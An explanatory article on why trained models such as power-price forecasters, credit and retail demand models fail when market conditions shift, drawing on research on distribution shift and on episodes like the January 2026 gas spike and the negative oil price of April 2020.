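# How trained models fail when conditions change: unstated assumptions, with evidence from algorithmic trading

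## What it means for a model to fail when conditions change

A trained model is a rule for prediction or action whose parameters are fitted to past data, called training data. Such models can score borrowers' credit, forecast tomorrow's electricity price, or buy and sell shares. People choose the rule's form and inputs, and a fitting procedure adjusts the parameters until the errors on the training data are small. Some models work for years and then fail within days, although nobody has changed them, because conditions no longer match those that produced the training data. Trading offers unusually good evidence on such failures because prices arrive daily and errors can be measured in money.

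A flexible enough model can reproduce its training data without being able to predict new cases, so small training errors are weak evidence that it will predict well. Builders therefore hold back some cases as test data and measure the model's average error on them. This estimates the generalisation error, which is the model's average error on data it was not fitted to. Traders use a similar check called a backtest, which applies a trading rule to past prices and adds up what it would have earned.

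All of this works only if future cases resemble the test cases. Coqueret and Laguerre (2025) note in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* that theoretical work on machine learning usually assumes this, and that the assumption may fail in financial markets. They re-ran a published method for timing the stock market over separate 15-year periods. It returned about 7% a month in 2005–2019 but about 0.5% a month in 1975–1989, so a backtest on either period alone would have poorly predicted returns in the other.

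### A power-price model without gas

A model can do well on a test and still be bad, as a small invented market shows. In this market, the price of electricity in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh) is 7 times the price of natural gas in dollars per million British thermal units (mmBtu), plus 10 dollars. The 7 is realistic. *An introduction to spark spreads* (2013), an explainer from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), uses a benchmark of 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour for a fairly new and efficient gas plant, which equals 7 mmBtu per MWh. The 10 dollars represent costs other than fuel, such as maintenance.

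During training, the gas price stays between 2.90 and 3.10 dollars, so the electricity price stays between 30.30 and 31.70 dollars. A model that doesn't use the gas price as an input predicts 31 dollars every day and is never off by more than 0.70 dollars. If gas prices are spread evenly over their range, the average error is 0.35 dollars, about 1% of the electricity price.

Now suppose the builder tests the model on days held back from the same period. Gas cost about 3 dollars on those days too, so the test again gives 0.35, and using different days or more of them makes no difference. A model with the true gas formula would do better in a market this simple, but real prices also move with weather, outages and demand. If we represent those influences as random noise with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, the root-mean-square test error is 5.00 dollars for the model with the gas formula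 and 5.02 for the model without gas, which is too small a difference to choose between them.

Then gas rises to 9 dollars. Electricity costs 73 dollars, but the model without gas still predicts 31. The error is 42 dollars, sixty times the largest in the test. The model's accuracy had depended on gas costing about 3 dollars, and nobody wrote this condition down because it always held in the data. Such a condition is a tacit assumption. Another example is that oil never trades below zero. Tacit assumptions enter a model in several ways, most obviously through the choice of inputs.

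Gas prices do move like this. From 5 to 16 January 2026, the US benchmark stayed between 2.82 and 3.13 dollars, according to the daily table in the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Natural Gas Spot Prices at the Henry Hub* (2026). On the next four trading days it was 4.00, 4.96, 8.42 and 30.72. Argus Media reported the last of these as a record daily high in nominal terms. In *Record natural gas stock withdrawals during week ending January 30, 2026*, Villar (2026) attributes the rise to Winter Storm Fern, which increased demand for heating, and to frozen equipment, which cut production.

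Few working models are as crude as a constant 31. Most include yesterday's electricity price, which already reflects yesterday's gas price. Ben Amor and Ziel (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*, fitted models to German power prices from 2018 to 2025. In the linear part of their combined model, the last price of the previous day had the most weight, and the weights on gas, coal, oil and carbon prices were close to zero. A model that relies on yesterday's price follows gas with a delay. If gas rises by a dollar a day, such a model is wrong by about 7 dollars every day, which is bad, but better than being wrong by 42. The delay was a problem in the European gas crisis of 2022. *Statistical electricity price forecasting* (2023) describes the trade-off in choosing a training period, though it doesn't name the assumption or its failure.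 A short period contains fewer outdated gas prices but makes the estimates less certain.

### Regimes and two kinds of shift

A regime is a period in which the relations between the relevant variables stay roughly the same. The European gas market was in one regime until mid-2021. *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks* (2024) reports that the market was oversupplied during this period and that relatively simple models, which extrapolate from recent prices, captured the short-term movements. Then Russian deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline fell, and a period of price spikes and high volatility began. Such a shift from one regime to another is called a regime change. It can be sudden, as in a storm, or take years.

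A model's inputs can change, or their relationship to the outcome can change, and the difference affects what a remedy can do. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, while the distribution of the outcome for given inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. Under concept drift, P(Y | X) itself changes, so the same inputs are associated with a different outcome. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives seasonal fluctuations as a typical source of covariate shift and regime changes as a source of concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcome, including covariate shift.

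Covariate shift occurs in the power-price example if the model takes the gas price as an input and that price rises from 3 to 9 dollars. Electricity still costs 7 times the gas price plus 10 dollars, so a model with the right formula stays accurate. But the model has to estimate the 7 from training data in which the gas price hardly moved. With 250 training days and the same 5-dollar noise as before, that estimate has a standard error of about 5.5. The forecast at a gas price of 9 dollars then has a standard error of about 33 dollars, so including gas as an input is not enough to make the forecast reliable.

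The PJM electricity market, the largest wholesale market in the US, provides an example of concept drift. The spark spread is the power price minus the cost of the gas used to produce the power. Kwon (2025), in *Spark and dark spreads indicate improved profitability*, reports that it averaged 21 dollars per MWh in January–November 2023 and 28 dollars in the same months of 2025. A model that forecast the power price by adding the 2023 average to the fuel cost would have been 7 dollars too low, on average, in those months of 2025, even if the gas price had not changed.

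However, which label applies depends on the model's inputs. A jump in the gas price is covariate shift for a model that has the gas price as an input. For a model that has only the calendar and the weather, it is concept drift, because the same inputs now come with a different electricity price. The PJM drift might likewise shrink or vanish in a model that also had demand and the available plants as inputs.

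Coqueret and Laguerre work out what this costs for linear models with fewer parameters than observations. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated inputs on a common scale, the expected squared error of the forecast, leaving aside the noise in the new outcome itself, approaches

(σ² + ‖θ_old‖²) · c/(1 − c) + ‖β_new − β_old‖² + ‖θ_new‖²

where σ² is the variance of the noise, c the number of parameters divided by the number of observations, β the coefficients of the inputs the model has, and θ the coefficients of relevant inputs it lacks. More data from the old regime make c smaller and so shrink the first term. They do nothing to the change in the coefficients or to the effect of the missing inputs.

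### From a large error to a catastrophe

A forecast that is wrong by 42 dollars loses no money until somebody trades on it. A trader using the model without gas might hold a short position of one lot for each dollar by which the price exceeds the forecast, having sold one MWh per lot in the hope of buying it back for less. This is sensible inside the old range, where a price above 31 does tend to fall back. The largest position in testing was 0.7 lots, but with electricity at 73 the trader would hold 42 lots, sixty times as many. The position grows with the error, so it is largest when the forecast is worst. Sizing positions by forecast is ordinary practice. For example, the market-timing strategy that Coqueret and Laguerre study holds stocks in proportion to their predicted return.

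Suppose the price of gas rises by $1 a day from $3 to $9, and the rule adjusts its position at each day's close. Each day's loss is then the position set at the previous close times that day's $7 rise in the electricity price.

| Day | Gas price | Power price | Forecast error | Lots sold short at close | Loss that day | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 38 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 14 | 14 | 49 | 49 |
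| 3 | 6 | 52 | 21 | 21 | 98 | 147 |
| 4 | 7 | 59 | 28 | 28 | 147 | 294 |
| 5 | 8 | 66 | 35 | 35 | 196 | 490 |
| 6 | 9 | 73 | 42 | 42 | 245 | 735 |

The most the rule could earn in a day in the old regime was 0.98 dollars, by holding 0.7 lots while the price fell across its whole range from 31.70 to 30.30. The loss from six days of rising gas prices therefore cancels 750 days of maximum gains, or about three years of trading. An error is catastrophic in this sense when one episode outweighs the gains of normal operation, either because the error lies far outside the training conditions or because somebody acts on it on a large scale. *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (Raman, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that rare outcomes add little to a model's average score but can still dominate its financial value.

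The size of a catastrophic error is roughly the product of the error itself, the exposure (how much the model's decisions can lose at a given moment), and the time before anyone intervenes. In the table, if a person had closed the position at the end of day 3, the loss would have been 147 dollars, a fifth of the six-day total. If the firm had capped the position at the 0.7 lots of the test, the loss over six days would have been 24.50 dollars, even with the same forecast error. Because this rule increases exposure in proportion to error, an error 60 times as large makes the product 3,600 times as large, before accounting for time. The product indicates only the scale of the loss, since the actual amount depends on how the price moves while the position is open.

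With actual gas prices from January 2026 in the invented formula, which real power prices follow only loosely, the rule loses about 6,300 dollars between 16 and 23 January, nearly all of it on the last day. By then it is short 194 lots. On the next trading day gas fell to 25.01 dollars, and the position would have earned back about 7,800 dollars. A trader with enough cash to hold it over the weekend would have come out ahead, even though the model was wrong by 194 dollars. Most traders would not have had the cash, and the fall in price was not guaranteed. In 2022 gas stayed expensive. EIA's *Average cost of wholesale U.S. natural gas in 2022 highest since 2008* (2023) reports that the benchmark averaged 6.45 dollars over the year, which would make the forecast in the invented market about 24 dollars too low on average for those twelve months.

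### Software faults and bad luck

A model can fail when conditions change without containing a bug, though people often look for one after a large loss. If a programmer had typed 13 instead of 31, the forecast would be wrong by about 18 dollars from the first day, in any weather, and rerunning the old test would expose the mistake. In the gas case, the rerun still gives an average error of 0.35 dollars because the program does what its builders intended. A bug can also be a tacit assumption, as when a line of code cannot process a negative price.

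Bad luck is harder to distinguish from failure caused by changed conditions. Even a correct model has losing days, and it implies how many to expect. Value at risk, for example, is the loss that a model expects to be exceeded only on a stated share of days. If the share is 1%, two or three breaches in a year of 250 trading days are no reason to distrust the model. The 42-dollar error is different because nothing in the old regime could have produced it, and while gas stays at 9 dollars, tomorrow's error will be as large and on the same side. Most real cases lie between these two. Ten errors in a row on the same side have a chance of 1 in 512 if errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, but daily gas prices are not independent, so such a run is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Raman and colleagues add that methods for flagging a change in the data do not establish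 whether it is noise, a temporary regime or something durable, which was also unknown on 23 January.

### Confidence outside the training conditions

In the example, the model still forecasts 31 when gas goes to 9 dollars, and the rule trades on that forecast. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made this kind of failure a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as one of five ways they thought machine learning systems could cause accidents. They wrote that when the data in use differ from the training data, systems may do badly and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". In their experience, speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy speech and were often highly confident in their wrong answers.

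*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that a model used under a different distribution from the one it was trained on should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. It said most systems came with an "extremely brittle implicit contract" that guaranteed good performance only if the training and test distributions were identical, which is rare in practice and difficult to check. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) later described the problem as brittleness in the face of extreme events, and gave the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to market aberrations.

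Amodei and colleagues assumed that a system in use would get few or no correct answers to compare itself with. A trader gets them once the price is known, and a recent result suggests that this feedback is essential. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) studied a model that ranks up to 100 US shares by expected return. The correlation between its 90-day rankings and the actual outcomes averaged about −0.07 in 2021 and about zero in 2024, so the rankings were worthless or slightly worse, and market volatility did not indicate the failure. The model also had an uncertainty score for each share. Pooled across shares, these scores separated bad days from good ones with an accuracy of about 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An index of how well recent rankings had turned out scored 0.72 on the same scale.

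If only the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, which is called pure concept drift, the inputs look the same as before, and so does any score that a fixed formula computes from them. Sanderink proves this. The proof is more solid than the numerical results, which come from a historical simulation on one narrow set of shares, using a ranking model that missed its own acceptance threshold in the final test period. Outcomes take time to arrive, 20 days at that model's main horizon, and the position stays open in the meantime.

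## How an unstated assumption enters a trained model

A power-price model can depend on the gas price even if nobody decided to ignore it. Many unstated assumptions enter this way, as by-products of ordinary choices about inputs, formulas and fitting methods. Others come from outside the model, when the people whose behaviour produced the data start to act differently. The remedy depends on how the assumption got in. Some assumptions can be removed by adding an input or changing the formula, but others cannot be removed using the old data.

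### A cause that never varied

Suppose a lender wants to forecast the share of floating-rate borrowers who miss a payment each month. The true share, in per cent, is 1 plus half the central bank's interest rate. The lender has 120 months of data, during which the interest rate stayed between 1.9% and 2.1%. A model without the interest rate fits a constant of about 2%, just as the power-price model without gas fits a constant. If the interest rate rises to 5%, the true share rises to 3.5%, and the model's forecast of about 2% is far too low.

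Adding the rate as an input may not help much, because common safeguards against overfitting can shrink the coefficients of inputs that barely varied in the training data. Ridge regression, for example, penalizes large coefficients. With one input, it multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient by S/(S + α), where S is the sum of the input's squared deviations from its mean and α is the strength of the penalty. For a rate spread evenly between 1.9% and 2.1%, S is about 0.4, and a penalty of 1 cuts the expected coefficient from 0.5 to 0.14. The forecast at a rate of 5% is then about 2.4%. If the rate had ranged from 1% to 3%, S would be 40 and the same penalty would cut the expected coefficient only to 0.49. Builders often rescale their inputs to a common spread first, which avoids this shrinkage, but the estimate is still imprecise, as it was for gas.

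Decision trees tend to drop such an input altogether. A decision tree sorts the training cases into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, then predicts the average outcome of the group that a new case matches. At each step, the fitting program picks the question that reduces the error most. In the lender's data, the interest rate accounts for a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points between months, so a question about almost any other relevant input reduces the error more.

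### A formula that excludes outcomes

A model that forecasts the logarithm of a price and converts the result back can only produce prices above zero, whatever its inputs. This limit applies even if the builder chose logarithms for convenience.

More often, the formula allows an outcome but gives it far too low a probability. Suppose a portfolio's daily returns average zero with a standard deviation of 1%, and two risk models describe them. One uses the normal distribution, and the other uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives large moves a higher probability. Their values at risk at the 1% level are similar, at 2.3% and 2.6% of the portfolio. If the t-distribution is correct, losses exceed the normal model's figure on 1.4% of days instead of 1%, or 3.4 times in a year of 250 trading days instead of 2.5. One year's count can't distinguish the two models. But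 a daily loss of more than 5% should occur about once in 14,000 years under the normal distribution and about once every two and a half years under the t-distribution.

### Extrapolation beyond the data

When an input lies outside the range of the training data, the forecast depends on how the model extends beyond that range. Suppose a shop has tried price cuts of between 10% and 40%, and wants to know what a 60% cut would do. A common choice is a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of sales is a straight line in the logarithm of the price. With a typical coefficient, a cut of c multiplies normal sales by (1 − c)^−2.5, so predicted sales grow without limit as the price approaches zero. A decision tree puts any cut above 40% in the same group as the deepest cuts in the data, so its prediction stays flat. Both predictions might be wrong. Perhaps customers can only use so much, and sales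 level off at about twice the normal amount.

| Price cut | Log-linear curve | Highest prediction of a tree fitted to that curve | A curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 9.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 55.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The figures are multiples of normal sales. Only the first two rows fall within the shop's experience. In the rows below, the log-linear model depends on the assumption that customers will keep responding at the same rate, and the tree depends on the assumption that they will respond no further.

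Neural networks are harder to characterise, because nobody chooses how they extrapolate beyond their training data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that flexible methods make almost no assumptions about the process behind the data, so they do very well where training data are dense but often deteriorate quickly elsewhere.

### Models that agree on the past and differ elsewhere

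Suppose a trucking company's costs equal twice an index of diesel prices, and the data come from years in which the diesel and crude oil indices were always equal. The rules "twice diesel", "twice crude" and "diesel plus crude" then give identical predictions in every training and test case. If refinery problems push the diesel index to 150 while the crude index stays at 100, the rules predict costs of 300, 200 and 250, respectively.

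Which rule the haulier gets depends on the fitting method. Ridge regression gives something close to "diesel plus crude", because equal coefficients have the smallest penalty. Gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in small steps, ends at the perfect rule nearest to its starting point, which programmers usually choose at random.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with about equally good test results. They retrained deep-learning systems for images, medical scans, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen or altered to probe a particular behaviour.

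The differences between the retrained models distinguish underspecification from what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, in which the best rule for the old data is wrong for the new conditions. In a structural failure, identically trained models should all show the same defect. With underspecification, the training procedure may be able to return a good rule, but the builder can't tell from ordinary test results whether it did.

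Different kinds of model can disagree in the same way. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) predicted ships' annual fuel use from tracking data. All their models came within a few per cent of the reported total in a held-out year, but they disagreed about what would happen if ships slowed down. Physically, engine power rises with the cube of speed, so a ship that covers the same distance 10% more slowly burns about 19% less fuel in its main engine. The pure machine-learning models predicted almost no saving. In a cost-benefit calculation for dry bulk ships, the benefits of slowing down exceeded the costs under the models with the physical response, but not under those with a flat response.

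Speed did vary in the shipping data, so constant speed does not explain the flat response. Kasahara and colleagues could not fully explain it by extrapolation or measurement error either. Their benchmark, the cube law, also has weaknesses. They cite an earlier study of tankers in which, at usual sailing speeds, fuel use responded less to speed than the law implies.

### People who respond to a policy or to the model

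In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted under one economic policy does not reliably predict the effects of another, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose workers ask for pay rises equal to the inflation they expect. Under a lax central bank, 80% of one year's inflation carries over into the next, so after a year of 5% inflation the workers expect and ask for 4%. A model fitted to these years accurately predicts pay rises of 0.8 times last year's inflation. Then the bank adopts a stricter policy under which only 20% carries over. After another year of 5% inflation, workers who understand the policy ask for 1%, but the model still predicts 4%. The workers still ask for the inflation they expect, but the model's 0.8 depended on the bank's old policy.

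Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, states the argument as a proposition. If a policy affects the economy only through the actions it leads to, a model that has captured the effect of those actions stays correct when the modeller substitutes a new policy, but a model fitted to the combined result of policy and economy does not. The proposition requires people's preferences and the available technology to stay the same when the policy changes. If people look ahead, as the workers do, the modeller must also work out their behaviour again under the new policy.

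Using a model can change the behaviour that produced its training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks recorded a doctor's judgement, so they will be missing if a clinic runs the network before a doctor examines the lesion. In markets, traders who adopt similar models can move the prices they fitted those models to.

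### A retail test with known answers

Sales records cannot show the effect of a price that no shop has charged. Iyer (2026), in *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen*, therefore generated artificial markets where the effect of any price is known. Each had 18 stores selling 20 items for 260 weeks. The merchants cut prices by 10% to 40%, and in three-quarters of the markets they timed the cuts for weeks when they expected strong demand. Sales followed the log-linear curve from the table above in some markets and the curve that levels off in others. In a third group, the curve had kinks. Cuts of up to 10% had no effect, larger cuts raised sales in a straight line to 1.6 times normal at 40%, and cuts beyond 40% raised them no further.

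Iyer compared a log-linear regression, LightGBM (a program that adds up the predictions of many decision trees), and a "world model". The world model is a neural network that keeps a numerical summary of each item's situation and updates it week by week under a given plan. Iyer trained all three on the first 252 weeks and used them to forecast the last eight, under the merchants' own plan and under eight plans they had not used. These included price cuts of 50% and 60%, lasting changes to the regular price, and promotions in quiet weeks.

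For a lasting 10% cut in the regular price, the world model predicted 6.4 times the true gain in sales, the log-linear model 6.1 times and LightGBM 3.9 times. The models had no record of the regular price. Iyer substituted the highest price of the last 12 weeks, so a lasting cut looked like a temporary one. In the log-linear markets, a temporary 10% cut raises sales by 30% and a lasting one by only 5.4%. Mistaking a lasting cut for a temporary one by itself overstates the gain 5.6 times, which accounts for most of the error. A merchant who set the regular price with the world model or the log-linear model would have given up 9.5% of revenue in those markets.

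For a 60% price cut, LightGBM predicted 0.1 times the true gain, because its trees predict a constant value beyond the range of cuts in the data. The log-linear model predicted 16.8 times the true gain in the markets where sales level off. The ratio is so large partly because the true gain is small. Iyer measured gains against the merchants' own plan, and in those markets going from a 25% cut to a 60% cut adds only about 17% of normal sales. Even so, the model's prediction amounts to a gain of nearly three times normal sales, and a merchant who ordered stock to match would have had a lot left unsold.

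Adding the missing input, the true regular price, helped only some of the models. In the log-linear markets, the log-linear regression's typical error on new plans fell from a factor of about 2.3 to 1.2. LightGBM barely improved. The world model's error rose from a factor of 2.9 to 5.2 because it now predicted almost no change in sales when the regular price changed. Its training had not forced it to give the new input a sensible effect.

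Accuracy on the usual plans was also not a safe way to choose between versions of a model. Across all 25 versions that Iyer compared, those that forecast the merchants' own plans better also tended to forecast new plans better, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.66. But among the 12 versions of the world model, the correlation was negative in five of the six settings where merchants timed their cuts for strong weeks. It reached −0.69 in one of them and was close to zero in another. The versions that fitted the history best had also picked up most of the coincidence between cuts and strong demand, so they overstated the effect of a cut. Iyer found a more extreme case in an artificial clinic where doctors gave larger doses to sicker patients. Without added rules, every model predicted that a higher dose would make patients worse, when it actually helped them.

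Iyer chose the response curves for these artificial markets, so the size of the errors may differ in real shops. On real supermarket data, a record of the regular price did not help with lasting price changes, although the data contained few such changes and the price records were imprecise.

### A bound on the error after a change

Ben-David and colleagues proved a result in 2010 that separates what a builder can measure before a change from what has to wait. It applies to models that sort cases into two classes, such as "the price will rise" and "the price will not". For any model h in the family that the builder is considering,

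R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + ½ d + λ

R_new(h) is the model's error rate under the new conditions. The three terms on the right limit how high it can be.

- **R_old(h)** is the error rate under the old conditions. Ordinary test data are enough to estimate it.
- **d** is a measure of how far the inputs have moved. Take two models from the family and find how often they disagree on old inputs and how often on new ones. Over all pairs of models, d is twice the largest difference between those two rates. An analyst can estimate it without knowing any outcomes, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new. If the classifier is right with probability a, averaged over the two groups, ½ d is roughly 2a − 1.
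- **λ** is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single model in the family can achieve. It is small if one model could do well in both regimes.

The last term covers pure concept drift. Suppose the inputs stay the same, but every "up" case becomes "down" and every "down" case becomes "up". Then d is zero. A model that was wrong on 10% of the old cases is wrong on 90% of the new ones. Every model's old and new error rates add up to 1 in this way, so λ is 1.

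Nobody can estimate λ before the change, because it depends on outcomes under the new conditions, and new inputs don't help until their outcomes are known. Estimating d in advance requires inputs that resemble those of the coming regime, perhaps from an earlier crisis. The bound is also loose. If a classifier can separate the regimes perfectly, ½ d is 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%.

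Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, adds the question of when the new regime arrives. The paper treats a market as switching between a calm and a crisis regime. If π is the share of crisis days in the training data and p the share in the period of use, the error rate changes by exactly

(p − π) · (R_crisis − R_calm)

If a model is wrong on 45% of calm days and 60% of crisis days, raising the share of crisis days from 5% to 25% adds 3 percentage points to its overall error rate. This increase is the change in the share of crisis days, |p − π|, times the difference between the two error rates. The 2010 result limits that difference to ½ d + λ, so the increase is at most |p − π| times (½ d + λ).

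Poudel tested this on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, using models that predicted whether an index would rise the next day. A classifier could tell calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, and ½ d was 0.93. When Poudel calculated the penalty, leaving out λ, with the share of crisis days that later occurred, its rank correlation with the change in the error rate was 0.73. Some of that agreement is automatic, since both quantities contain p − π. When Poudel used only the training data, the correlation was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Although crisis days were easy to recognise, the training data did not show what share of the next two years they would make up.

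Crisis days come in runs, so a long record is less informative than the same number of independent days. Suppose a crisis begins on 1% of calm days and ends on 4% of crisis days. By Poudel's formula, eight years of daily data (about 2,000 days) then count as only about ten independent blocks. If the training data contain no crisis at all, more data may not help. Two markets can be identical in calm periods and behave in opposite ways in a crisis. A builder with only calm data cannot tell them apart, so any rule fitted to those data will do badly in at least one of them.

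### Structured against flexible models

Theory might determine what a model does outside the old regime if data cannot. A structured economic model has built-in constraints, such as the rule that total spending must equal total output, which also apply to conditions that have never occurred. Such a model may therefore extrapolate better than a flexible one. If the constraints are wrong, though, the flexible model should be less affected because it does not depend on them.

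*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the better evidence that structure helps a model transfer to new groups of people. Andrews and colleagues fitted two economic theories of risk and two flexible methods to some groups and tested them on others. Each model predicted the sure sum that people consider as good as a given lottery. The flexible methods were usually slightly more accurate within a single group, but their worst results across groups were much worse than those of the economic theories. To compare the models, they divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods could reach when fitted to the new group itself. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 2.6 for cumulative prospect theory, one of the economic theories, and 6.4 for a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees.

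However, when all the groups had seen the same lotteries, the theories and the flexible methods transferred about equally well. Structure therefore helped with covariate shift but made little difference under concept drift, where people responded differently to the same lotteries. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, discusses this result alongside a study of cash-transfer programmes in which structural models gave better recommendations for new settings. It concludes that more evidence is needed on how widely the advantage of structure holds.

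Xu compared the two approaches on economies simulated with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which economists use to work out how households and firms respond to shocks and policies. Xu trained several models on ordinary shocks and tested them on shocks five times as large. In the simplest economy, the error of a transformer, a highly flexible neural network, rose from below 0.1 on ordinary shocks to 3.8 on the large ones, on a scale where each variable normally has a standard deviation of 1. The error was about 0.4 for a small, plain network and 0.25 for a linear regression. Approximate structure was not reliable either. A linearised version of the true economy, which is accurate only near normal conditions, had an error of 0.80, about twice that of the small network.

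The networks improved most when Xu used the full structural model to generate their training data, including rare shocks and policy changes. After a change in government spending policy, the transformer's error was 0.3 instead of 2.9. This training data covered the range of policies in the test, so the networks no longer had to extrapolate. More importantly, the simulated economies obeyed the structural model exactly. Xu accepts that a wrong model could generate data that look reliable but are wrong, but did not test how much harm this would do.

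*SciML in the Wild* (2026) is closer to such a test. It compared forecasts of real economic data for 23 countries and found that methods with fewer built-in constraints did better in most of them, especially in crises. This is stronger evidence against badly chosen constraints than for flexibility, because one of the two best methods was ARIMA, a simple linear extrapolation from past values, and most of the forecasts were worse than predicting the average.

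The comparison is cleaner in Iyer's markets because the right constraints are known. Iyer gave the models three rules: sales never fall as a cut deepens, the gain may level off, and a lasting price change has its own effect. Where the rules could reproduce the true curve, which levels off, the log-linear model was best. It typically missed by a factor of 1.2, against 1.3 for the world model and 1.8 for LightGBM. In the markets with kinks, where the rules could not reproduce the curve, the world model beat the log-linear model in 36 of 40 when both used the rules. The results were similar on real supermarket data. For one chain's price cuts that were deeper than any in training, the log-linear model with the rules was off by 126% of sales in total, the world model with the rules by 56%, and LightGBM without them by 53%. Even the mildest rule could be wrong, because shoppers may take a very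 deep cut as a sign of poor quality and buy less.

Very large models can also limit the damage from a change simply by forecasting less. The error formula of Coqueret and Laguerre in the previous section was for linear models with fewer parameters than observations. When there are more parameters than observations, so that c is above 1, the expected squared error approaches

(σ² + ‖θ_old‖²)/(c − 1) + ‖β_new − β_old‖²/c + (1 − 1/c)‖β_new‖² + ‖θ_new‖²

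The change in the coefficients now counts only 1/c as much. But the error gains another term, (1 − 1/c)‖β_new‖², because the fitting method pulls the forecasts towards zero and they miss part of the new signal. Suppose the noise variance is 1, no relevant inputs are missing, the squared coefficients add up to 1, and the regime change reverses the sign of every coefficient. With half as many parameters as observations, the error is 5. With twice as many it is 3.5, and with ten times as many it is 1.4. Always forecasting zero would give an error of 1. Coqueret and Laguerre found a similar trade-off when they used such models to time the stock market. The settings that gave more consistent returns across 15-year periods also pushed the average return towards zero.

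Kasahara and colleagues combine the two approaches in hybrid models. A flexible component corrects the overall level of the fuel forecast but never receives the ship's speed or anything calculated from it, so the response to speed comes entirely from the structured part. Simply rescaling the engineering formula worked about as well, with almost no bias in the totals and the full physical response to speed. The hybrids still depend on the assumption that a correction learned at the old speeds applies at new ones, which data from the old speeds cannot confirm.

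## Models that assumed oil prices would stay in their historical range

On 20 April 2020, a contract for West Texas Intermediate (WTI), a US crude oil, ended the day at minus 37.63 dollars a barrel. WTI contracts had traded for 37 years without going below zero, so any price history available to model builders contained only positive numbers. Some models could not represent a negative price. But the exchange had been publicly preparing for negative prices since 3 April, so the day also shows what happens when people learn about an assumption shortly before it fails.

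### The day the price went below zero

A WTI futures contract obliges the seller to deliver 1,000 barrels of oil at Cushing, Oklahoma, in a stated month, and the buyer to take them. Most buyers don't want the oil, so they sell the contract before it expires and, if they still want to bet on the oil price, buy one for a later month. The contract for May 2020 expired on 21 April, and anyone who still held it then needed somewhere to put the oil. A negative price means the holder pays someone else to take the contract. At minus 37.63 dollars a barrel, getting rid of one contract cost 37,630 dollars.

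The main official account is the *Interim Staff Report* (2020) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. According to the report, the pandemic had cut demand for oil, and a group of producing countries had agreed to record production cuts that would not start until 1 May, so unsold oil went into storage. The tanks at Cushing were about half full in mid-March and 76% full by 17 April, and some press reports said traders had booked most or all of the remaining space. WTI fell from $61.18 on 2 January to $18.27 on 17 April.

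Many traders also still had to get out of the May contract. Open interest, the number of contracts outstanding, was 108,593 when trading for 20 April began, compared with an average of 64,101 at the same stage over the previous 12 months. Traders with no oil business to hedge held 54% of the contracts to buy, and almost all of them had to sell or switch to a later month before expiry. There were few orders for them to trade against. On average, orders at the best available price covered only four or five contracts, about half as many as a week earlier.

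| Time (US Eastern) | Price of the May contract, dollars |
|---|---|
| Sunday 19 April, 6:00 p.m., start of trading | 17.73 |
| Monday 20 April, 2:08 p.m. | 0 |
| 2:28 p.m. | −39.55 |
| 2:29 p.m., lowest price | −40.32 |
| 2:30 p.m., settlement | −37.63 |
| Tuesday 21 April, settlement | 10.01 |

The settlement price is the official price for the day. The exchange calculated it from trades in the two minutes before 2:30 p.m. Only the May contract went negative, while the June contract settled at about 20.43 dollars.

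The exchange had circuit breakers, which pause trading in a contract for two minutes if its price moves by 15% within an hour. They paused the May contract more than 30 times, starting shortly before 1 p.m., but the price kept falling. These pauses did not halt the whole market because most trading had already moved to the June contract. A pause helps by giving buyers a few minutes to react, so it does little when there are hardly any buyers.

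### What the staff report leaves unexplained

The CFTC staff wrote in their report that storage, open interest and thin trading "coincided with" the fall in oil prices and may have influenced it. They added in a footnote that they did not identify a root cause. CFTC Commissioner Dan Berkovitz called the report "incomplete and inadequate" on the day it was published (*Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, 2020).

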